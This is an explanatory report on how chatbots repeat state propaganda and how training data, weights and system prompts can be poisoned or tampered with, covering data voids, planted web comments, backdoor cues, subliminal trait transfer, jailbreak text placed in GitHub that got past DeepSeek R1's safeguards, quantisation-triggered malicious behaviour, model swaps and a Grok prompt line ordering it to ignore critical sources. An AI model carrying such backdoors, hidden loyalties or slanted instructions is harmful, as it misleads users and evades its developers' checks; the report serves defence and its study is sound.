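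Two researchers put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per model for each question. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report that answers matched Kremlin narratives less than 10 per cent of the time, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models gave the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

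Greene and Shapiro say that earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but that explanation is incomplete. A small test gives a less certain result, but chance alone is as likely to make it too low as too high. Bias in one direction comes from how the testers choose their questions and score the answers.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

An October 2025 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, shows how large this effect can be. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) wrote three questions on each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine. One question was neutral, one assumed a pro-Russian view, and one, labelled "malicious" in the study, demanded material to support such a view. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered all 15 questions in five languages,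 for a total of 300 answers.

The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones. The study's headline figure is 18 per cent because it used equal numbers of each. A larger share of malicious questions would have raised that figure for the same chatbots.

The results also depend on what a study counts as a failure. ISD's measure counts a citation of Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs even when the chatbot is accurately reporting the ministry's own position. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) more broadly counts citations of state-aligned outlets from several countries, including Russia, Qatar, Turkey and China. It found them in 57 per cent of answers to questions about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda*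 (2026). FDD counted citations because there is no universal standard for measuring bias. Citations are easier to check, but they don't show whether the chatbot endorsed or rebutted the source.

| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 10 chatbots | On 15 false stories that Pravda had spread | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 4 chatbots | 13 prompts, 10 of them on narrow claims | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
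| Alyukov and colleagues, 4 chatbots | The same 13 prompts | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 5 models | 6,000, drawn from propaganda and from news | Matching a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 4 chatbots | 15 on the war, in five languages | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| FDD | On global conflicts | Citing state-aligned media from any of several countries | 57% |

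Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to how chatbots behave now, because it covers the most questions and the newest models, and their news questions come closest to what people ordinarily ask. NewsGuard's figure may still fairly describe how ten chatbots handled 15 difficult stories in early 2025, but outsiders can't check it without the prompts and scoring rules. None of the tests measured what real users ask, and only the AI companies have that information.

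### Whether data voids explain the links

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, not successful LLM grooming. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from the ten narrow prompts: 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from those that matched Pravda articles. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The team reasons that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared for every kind of prompt. To be shown a Pravda link, a user would therefore have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

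The data fit the idea that chatbots are vulnerable mainly in data voids, but they don't rule out grooming. Flooding the web with articles works best on subjects that nobody else covers, so a groomer's links would also appear mainly in voids. One answer can involve both, because grooming refers to why somebody published a page and a data void refers to what else the search engine could find. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, also sees no contradiction between this study and the trend that NewsGuard identified.

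The team's best reply is that Pravda mostly copies and translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western media cover heavily, whereas a network designed to exploit voids would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects. This is reasonable evidence against careful targeting, but weaker evidence against bulk grooming, in which the publisher covers everything and waits to see what chatbots pick up.

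Data voids also don't obviously explain most of the false answers. Gemini confirmed a false claim in 13.5 per cent of its answers in each city, which works out at 14 of the study's 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. In the other 17 false answers, the chatbot may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, or read a Pravda page without citing it. The team thinks the chatbots are unlikely to have made the claims up, since several gave the same false answer to the same prompt.

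Attention to Pravda may also have distracted people from more ordinary sources. Only two links in ISD's 300 answers led to the network. The other state-attributed sources included openly Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and sites that the US and other governments have tied to Russian intelligence agencies. But Claude cited Pravda sites several times in a German test of 675 queries to five AI systems, according to a summary by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that tracks disinformation.

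### A sanctioned outlet with little competition

The British think tank Demos tested what happens when a chatbot looks up claims from a single unreliable publisher. The publisher was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. For *GEO for Geopolitics*, published in 2026, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They asked five models about the claims in English, French and German and collected 3,000 answers.

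*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of the answers could have served the propagandists. These answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that a source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. An answer can leave out the sanctions and still be accurate, so the first two figures can't be added together to give the share of answers that were propaganda.

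The claims were well suited to finding data voids because reliable outlets rarely report on invented events. In one answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation's own article as evidence for the story about human meat. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model, which it had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral Small 3.2 supported a claim about President Zelensky and cryptocurrency mining. Mistral said the test used the raw model rather than its finished product. The 16.6 per cent figure may therefore not apply to the companies' own chatbots.

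Miller and colleagues call this deliberate manipulation, and one of the Demos researchers told Nilsson-Julien that hundreds of small technical details made the foundation's pages more visible than they should have been. *Haversack of RAG*, on the blog flyingpenguin, agrees that chatbots accept the premise of leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but objects that the report doesn't show Russia rigged the sites for AI models. The objection is fair as far as the technical details go, because website owners have used such methods for decades to rise in ordinary search results. Finding them on a site doesn't show whether its owner was targeting chatbots.

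### Companies and other governments

Businesses openly pay for this kind of influence through generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of making chatbots more likely to retrieve, cite or summarise particular content. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field and cites a projection that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034. Hannah Perry, a co-author of the Demos report, told Nilsson-Julien that GEO for brands includes writing new material for language models and editing existing online content, using Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A firm that can get chatbots to recommend a mattress could use the same skills to promote one government's account of the Karsel disaster. Miller says the report accuses GEO companies only of developing techniques that states could adopt, not of working for states.

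At least one government other than Russia's has reportedly begun paying for such content. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* draws on filings under the US law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. The filings include two invoices involving Havas Media, an advertising agency working for Israel, and a contractor called Piro. One, dated 30 April 2026, totals $900,000 for developing the project, including audience research, scriptwriting and distribution planning. The other is for a further $100,000 for two months of work. This is much better evidence of who paid than researchers have for most influence campaigns, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

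### Blocking and down-ranking sources

A developer's quickest defence is a blocklist of sites that its chatbot may not retrieve. ISD recommends that AI companies build and share one for Russian state-attributed sources, or at least label those sources clearly. The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022, so parts of such a list already exist. But in September 2026 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave EU users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Maristany de las Casas has asked the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots' answers.

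Publishers can get around a list of names by changing theirs. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that RT registered a second domain within days of the ban, and that it still worked throughout the EU four years later. RT's mirror sites share IP addresses with the blocked original, so a blocklist of those addresses would catch them, but it would miss copies on unrelated sites. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes when asked the same question in Italian, Spanish and German. To block that page, a developer would have to recognise the article's text instead of its address.

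FDD advises developers to rank state-controlled media lower rather than ban them. A chatbot can then still quote a government's position from the government's own press. Down-ranking should work well for questions that many outlets cover, since the chatbot will fill the few sources it uses with better pages. But if every page about the Karsel inspection is bad, a bad page will still come first. Down-ranking is therefore weakest in data voids, where the evidence suggests chatbots most need help.

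Removing bad sources from the citations doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, but that Claude was best at correcting the Kremlin's perspective and ChatGPT rarely agreed with the Kremlin's positions. A company that judged its chatbot only by the sources it cites could miss false claims that the model had learned in training or found on a site that wasn't on any list of bad sources.

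### Showing sources or declining to answer

Visible citations let a careful user notice that a claim comes from a single unfamiliar website, but they help only if the user recognises the site or the chatbot explains what it is. When DFRLab questioned ChatGPT and Gemini in early 2025, the chatbots used Pravda articles without mentioning the network's links to Russia, even though other sources they listed documented those links. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to Pravda without using it to support a false claim. Only one of them explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". That phrase would be accurate for Karsel, but it makes a debunked fabrication about biological weapons look like an open question.

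Links in chatbot answers also bring readers to propaganda sites. AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last three months of 2025, according to an Insight News Media investigation reported by the Ukrainian news outlet Espreso. These visits were a small fraction of the traffic to the larger sites. A chatbot could avoid this by naming a source without linking to it, but users would then find it harder to check the answer.

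Chatbots can also decline to answer when they find nothing reliable. Search engines show warning banners for some queries that hit data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing these warnings on to chatbots. They note, however, that search engines apply the warnings inconsistently. A chatbot would also need to count independent reports rather than pages, since Pravda can publish one story in dozens of languages. It would still make mistakes. When a small local newspaper is the first to reveal that nobody had inspected a dam for nine years, its article closely resembles a planted one in search results, because no other site has the story.

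Refusing a question because of its wording is a cruder approach. ISD praises Gemini for sometimes declining its biased and malicious questions. But the malicious questions included a request for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians, and ChatGPT found verified sources on alleged war crimes as well as the reposted RT article. A chatbot that refused this question but answered the same one about Russians would not be neutral.

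For most data voids, the chatbot can describe what it found, without staying silent or sounding falsely confident. It could tell the student that only one website gives a date for the Karsel inspection, that the upstream government owns the site, and that no independent source confirms the date. But the chatbot often doesn't know who runs a site, and the void remains for the next person who asks. Alyukov and colleagues therefore also want search companies to work with news organisations to publish reliable pages on neglected subjects before somebody else fills the gap.

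## Tracing and filtering training data

A developer can quickly remove a bad page from a chatbot's search results, but not from a model that has already learned from it. Further training may weaken what the model learned, though DFRLab considers a full and very expensive retrain the only real fix. Dealing with planted text before training is cheaper, but the developer needs to know where each document came from and needs filters that remove the bad ones.

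### Following one document

Suppose a crawler saves an article about the Karsel dam from a newspaper in the downstream country. The article reports that inspectors had warned of cracks, and a stranger's comment below it blames saboteurs. A useful provenance record would follow the page through every step. This example is invented, but its steps are like those of the Olmo developers.

| Step | What the record holds |
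|---|---|
| Capture | The web address, the time, the site's licence or terms of use, and a hash of the saved page |
| Text extraction | The tool and its version, which passages were comments, and a hash of the extracted text |
| Filtering | Each rule or classifier, the page's score and the pass mark |
| Duplicate removal | The addresses of the copies that the developer deleted |
| Rewriting | The model that rewrote the page, its version and instructions, and a hash of the new text |
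| Training | The version of the dataset, and when in the run the model saw the page |

Each hash is a fingerprint that changes if the text does, so the developer can use the hashes to check that the text leaving the extraction tool is the same text that enters the filters. If an employee edits the article in between, the hashes won't match. The developer also has to keep the hashes in the kind of signed log that the NSA guidance recommends, because otherwise the employee could replace the old hash with a new one.

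Suppose a year later somebody notices the same comment under thousands of other articles. The developer can use this record to list the copies that reached its training set, see which models were trained on them, and leave the copies out next time. Without the record, the developer would have to search trillions of tokens for the comment's wording, which the rewriting step may have changed.

### What a record can prove

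People might cite such a record as evidence that the text came from the newspaper's site, that the model trained only on this dataset, or that the text is true or harmless.

The claim about the site is the easiest to support. If the crawler's operator signs the hash at the moment of capture, nobody can alter the saved page later and still have it match the hash. But a reader still has to trust the operator, and the address doesn't identify the writer, since the stranger's comment has the newspaper's address too. An address can also change hands when a domain lapses, and other sites often copy text, as they did with text from Chinese state media.

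A provenance record cannot prove that a text is true or harmless. The RT article about biological weapons laboratories would still be false even if its record were complete and correctly signed. A record can only help a person or a filter judge the text, for instance by identifying the publisher.

Whether a model trained on a particular dataset and nothing else is a technical question, and researchers have made real progress on it.

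### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces an outside verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government doing this would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined, so a practical procedure has to use far less.

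In their version, the developer hands over its data, its code and the copies of the weights it saved during training. The verifier then reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each one starts at a saved copy and ends close to the next. An earlier scheme of this kind had a serious weakness, because a cheat could invent a second training history that ended in the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that the model would then appear to have been both trained and not trained on the same examples.

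To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the data determine how training runs. The developer computes

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks. The result, s, fixes both the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing one character in one document scrambles the whole order, so a developer can't train on one dataset and afterwards find a slightly different one that fits the same history.

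The verifier can check the order of the training data with little computation because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. For each saved copy of the weights, the test subtracts the model's penalty on a document d from its average penalty on text it never trained on. The difference should jump just after the point where the developer says the model saw d. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, the team needed to test only 1 per cent of the data. They estimated that their new checks took 1.3 per cent as much computation as training.

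This works well against a developer who claims to have used data it left out, but poorly against one who secretly adds data, because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. Repeating part of the training exposes an addition only if the verifier picks the part where the added data was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors, which are what a saboteur inside the company would use.

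*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer, with software that runs alongside training. At every update, the software records a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after, and adds the entry to a signed chain. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Because the chain covers every change from the first weights to the last, an undeclared update would have to be hidden within a recorded one. When data was added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system detected it almost every time. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, and training it took at most 19 per cent longer than usual.

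The random checks explain most of this. If a developer hides undeclared text in *k* updates and the software repeats a random share *p* of all updates, the chance of catching at least one tampered update is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance is 92 per cent for 250 tampered updates and above 99 per cent for 500. If the developer puts all the undeclared text in one update, the chance is only 1 per cent. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly through training, so their results don't cover this case, though a single update might be too little to teach a model anything lasting.

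The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that the developer runs on its own machines and is assumed to be unable to copy or alter. How much outsiders can verify depends on how open the model is. If the developer publishes the data and the weights, anyone can check what was and wasn't used in training. If it publishes only the weights, outsiders can still check that particular texts, such as the questions in a test, were not used. Liu and Sharma offer no such check for models that people can reach only through a company's servers, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

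Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a company show what data it trained a model on while keeping that data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of documents about Karsel from each country. Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. One of the faster systems that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

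Post-training is harder to cover. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during training, so the developer can't hash that data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a limitation of Choi and colleagues' method. Liu and Sharma record data as the model uses it, which should in principle avoid the problem, but they report tests only on pretraining.

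Even a perfect proof would not keep out the comment under the Karsel article, because the comment is part of the declared dataset. The proof would confirm that the model had learned from it. These methods protect against dishonest developers, employees and intruders, but filters have to catch manipulative text from the open web.

### Filtering by source

The simplest filter is a list of sites to leave out. After finding Pravda pages in Common Crawl, DFRLab recommended that developers audit the archive and remove such material before training. Excluding listed sites is worth doing and takes little effort, but it misses copies of their articles on other sites. A developer could catch more by searching its whole dataset for wording that matches those articles, as Waight and colleagues did in their research, but removing the matches would also delete honest articles that quote them at length.

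A source filter can also look for risky kinds of page. Graf and colleagues propose two methods, which they haven't tested. The first gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The second compares copies of the same page from different crawls to flag comments added between crawls. This comparison should also reveal when a lapsed domain's new owner has replaced everything on it. But it needs an earlier copy, which Common Crawl may not have, and it could flag news sites, which constantly change their pages for good reasons.

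The team suggests removing comments or filtering them separately. This would leave most of the web untouched, although comments are the main content of discussion forums. Website owners could also help. WordPress, the most common publishing software in the team's sample, runs about four fifths of the comment forms that don't require an account. Its makers could close more of these openings by changing the default settings than any single AI developer could by filtering.

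Attackers can also plant text in places that a filter for comments would not cover. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public GitHub repositories, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used it to train its R1 model. They say the text later let users get past the model's safety rules.

### Filtering by content

Quality classifiers grade a page's writing, so even absurd claims can pass. In one simulation by Graf and colleagues, a page carrying a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the pass mark for its topic. Attackers seem to gain little from studying the filters. The team had a language model revise its planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, but the revised comments did not pass significantly more often.

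Duplicate removal didn't remove the planted comments either, because the tool compared whole documents, and two articles with the same comment underneath are still different documents. A tool that compared passages would detect one sentence repeated across thousands of pages, but it would be less useful against comments that make the same claim in different words.

Developers can also have an AI model read a sample of documents and report anything suspicious. This works better when the problem is common. The Olmo team had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. If 250 of them were poisoned, a random sample of a million would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including even one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. A slant is much easier to sample. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, where 1.64 per cent of documents matched state-coordinated media, a sample of just 1,000 would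 contain about 16. A developer worried about Karsel could do better still by having the reviewer read every document that mentions the dam. But the reviewer is also a trained model, and may share the slant it is meant to detect.

### What rewriting removes

Having a model rewrite the dataset also filters it, but most planted claims about companies remained when Graf and colleagues tested this. They tested four kinds of planted text and told the model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

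| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers attached to a cue | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the cue |
| A cue followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A cue followed by a repeated question | 1.0% |

About three of 250 documents meant to make a model write gibberish would survive rewriting. Rewriting also separates most harmful answers from their cue, which should prevent the backdoor from forming but leaves the harmful text in the dataset. A planted opinion usually survives because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning, and rewriting might even improve the wording of the comment about Karsel. The experiment used an artificial-looking cue. A cue made of ordinary words, like the more successful one in the agent experiments, might survive more often.

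### Traits that no reader can see

Rewriting also replaces human writers with a model, and text written by a model can carry more than its meaning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
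3. They throw away every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says cats more often than before.

Neither a human reader nor a filter that searches for references to cats would flag those lists, but they do differ slightly from ordinary ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models, so something other than number frequency must account for the rest.

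Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full weights. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent, when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it.

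Tang and colleagues got the effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. For each pair of models, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
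|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the weakest pairings did this more often than chance would explain. But most of these gains are small, the models had at most about a billion parameters, and a preference for bears is very different from a view on who destroyed a dam. Prose may pose a greater risk of passing on preferences than numbers do. Tang and colleagues point to two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered text.

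One remedy is to ban the symbols that carry the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this while the teacher was generating its output. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, banning the most overused character made another one stand out. When they banned all digits, a teacher with a preference for snails began writing "snail" in its lists, and when they banned that word, it wrote fragments of the word. Still, the widest ban they tested cut transfer of the trait to a student to a quarter, even though most of the difference between the teachers' outputs remained. Disabling the part of the teacher's network that wrote the trait into its numbers halved the transfer, but this requires access to the teacher's weights and knowledge of which trait to look for.

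A model can influence training without writing any text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden preference can pass to a student model through the judge's scores alone. The effect appeared in only some of the 48 combinations tested. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model with the same preference.

Developers can't rely on content filters to find such traits, so they have to rely more on provenance records. These should list the model responsible for each synthetic document and each grade, along with its version and instructions. If a developer later discovers that one of its models had a secret loyalty, it can find everything that model wrote or scored. Developers can also avoid the riskiest arrangement by choosing a teacher from a different family than the student. None of this helps with machine-written pages from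 the open web, because nobody knows which model wrote them.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system offered to Californians since January 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

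These topics resemble the entries in a provenance record, but they describe whole datasets instead of single documents. A developer must say whether it used synthetic data, but it doesn't have to name the model that generated the data, list individual works or publish hashes. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad groups such as public material, data from partners and information from users. A reader could learn from it that the company used public web pages, but not whether it used the Karsel newspaper.

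Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak and is too vague, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people judge where a system's biases might come from. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state, arguing in a brief summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs this information because a few large companies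 otherwise control it.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template covers the large public datasets a developer used and the web domains it scraped most heavily. A summary could show that a state newspaper was a major source, but it would miss a small site with 250 poisoned pages. Both laws rely on developers to describe their data honestly, since neither requires a proof of training data.

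### Who benefits from openness

Outsiders can't search most commercial training data, so much of what researchers know about planted text comes from open datasets such as CulturaX and FineWeb. Attackers can read these datasets too, and Graf and colleagues warn that open developers reveal their exact sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could use to choose targets. The danger is probably greatest for languages with little text online, where the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of the data. DFRLab adds that developers of open models and smaller companies are more likely to depend on public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously.

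The evidence so far favours publishing training data and filters. Graf and colleagues gave their simulated attacker the real filters and it gained almost nothing, although they left open whether choosing the right websites would work better. Secrecy also gives limited protection when most developers start from the same public archive. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing its data and filters only after training ends, when an attacker can no longer change that model. It could publish hashes of the data beforehand, so that auditors can later confirm that it released the data it used. A company that won't publish at all could still let an auditor inspect the data in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

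## Protecting weights, system prompts and software from tampering

A developer that screens all of its training data can still end up serving a model that someone altered after training. The weights are files that people copy from one machine to another, and anyone who controls one of those machines could change them. Model signing lets recipients check that the files are the ones the developer signed.

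### How model signing works

A model usually consists of several files: the weights, often in many parts, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a common format for signing them all together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format. If the developer of the Karsel chatbot used it, the process would go like this:

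1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a new one without the private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files as they were.
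5. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, it rejects the model.

Suppose an intruder changes one weight out of billions from 0.0213 to 0.0214. The file's size wouldn't change, and the chatbot's answers probably wouldn't either. But a hash function such as SHA-256 turns each file into 256 bits, and changing a single number flips about half of them. The shortened hashes below are invented.

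| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed before loading | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 4be1…90c7 | 4be1…90c7 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | d03a…7f15 | d03a…7f15 | Yes |
| Weights, part 1 | 62f8…b4a9 | 62f8…b4a9 | Yes |
| Weights, part 2 | 9c41…e2d8 | 17fa…60b3 | No |

If the intruder also puts the new hash in the manifest, the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest. But the intruder could sign the altered manifest with a different key, and that signature would be valid. The recipient therefore has to check who signed the model, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends doing this before checking anything else.

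Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping such a key for long. The signer gets a certificate tied to their identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a transparency log records the signing. This leaves a record if a rogue insider tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. Sigstore's developers say the method prevents such releases, but the record helps only if somebody at the company reads the log.

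The timing of the signature matters too. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed models automatically as people uploaded them. Neither signature would reveal a change an insider made between the end of training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants developers to sign as early as possible and again when they publish. Recipients should check the signature right after downloading a model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

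### What a signature leaves out

A signature proves only that the files haven't changed since somebody signed them. If planted documents gave the model a backdoor during training, the developer signs the backdoor too, and the poisoned model passes verification. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A developer can also sign other claims about the model, such as which dataset the developer used or how the model scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. If the Karsel developer signed a false statement that its chatbot had passed a neutrality test, customers who found out could trace the statement to the developer and stop trusting its claims.

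Some file formats are dangerous even with a valid signature. Pickle, a general-purpose format for the programming language Python, can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens the file. If a malicious developer signs such a file, verification succeeds and the commands run. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that organisations might add to their signature checks. Safetensors is a safer format for storing weights because it cannot run code, though the weights themselves can still be poisoned. The format's owner, Hugging Face, has offered it to the foundation behind the AI software PyTorch, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

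The model's signature also doesn't cover the other software on the server, much of which comes from outside developers. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a March 2026 case in which a compromised Python package with 97 million monthly downloads intercepted credentials for AI services. An attacker with an operator's credentials might be able to rewrite a chatbot's system prompt without touching the signed weights.

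Many users also quantise models, which means rounding the weights to shorter numbers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This changes the weight files, so the original signature no longer applies, and whoever did the rounding has to sign the new version. Sharif cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time in hiding malicious behaviour that appeared only in the quantised model. The proposed remedy is a signed record of how much the rounding changed each layer, which could expose someone who tampered with the weights while rounding them. It would be less useful against an attacker who designed the original weights to turn malicious under ordinary rounding, because the changes would look normal.

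### Swapped models and signed answers

An attacker can train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about this model swap attack than about direct edits to the weights. They recommend periodically checking the running model against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware channel that compromised software can't fake. This is much harder during training because the weights change with every update, so there is no fixed reference.

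They also warn that an attacker could replace the system prompt with one that contains a backdoor's trigger. This would activate the backdoor for every user at once, even if the trigger would otherwise rarely appear.

The student asking about Karsel can't check any of this, because the weights stay on the operator's servers. Sharif proposes that the chatbot's software sign every answer. The developer would sign a record of the training data and then a record of the weights, and the operator would sign a record of the deployed system. Each record would contain the hash of the one before. The signature on an answer would cover the answer, the question, the time and the hash of the weights. The student's software could then confirm that the answer came from a particular model and that nobody altered it on the way. The scheme is also meant to expose operators who quietly replace an expensive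 model with a cheaper one.

An operator that holds the signing keys could lie about which weights it is running, so Sharif's deployment record includes a report from secure hardware. The scheme's protection against a dishonest operator depends heavily on that report. Neither the deployment record nor the answer's signature has a field for the system prompt, which is a bigger gap for anyone worried about slant. An operator could add a line to the prompt blaming saboteurs for the Karsel disaster without changing the hash of the weights. The hash of the question might include the system prompt, but a user who couldn't see the prompt couldn't check that hash.

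The proposal is also far from being used. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, submitted it on 31 March 2026 with an expiry date of 2 October 2026. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and Sharif wrote that no production system signed individual answers in this way.

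### Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is a few paragraphs of ordinary language, but changing one sentence can alter a chatbot's answers to everyone. In 2025, changes to the system prompt caused several public failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee and said Musk was not involved, according to Fortune (2025). The company removed the line. Users could find it because xAI did not hide its prompts.

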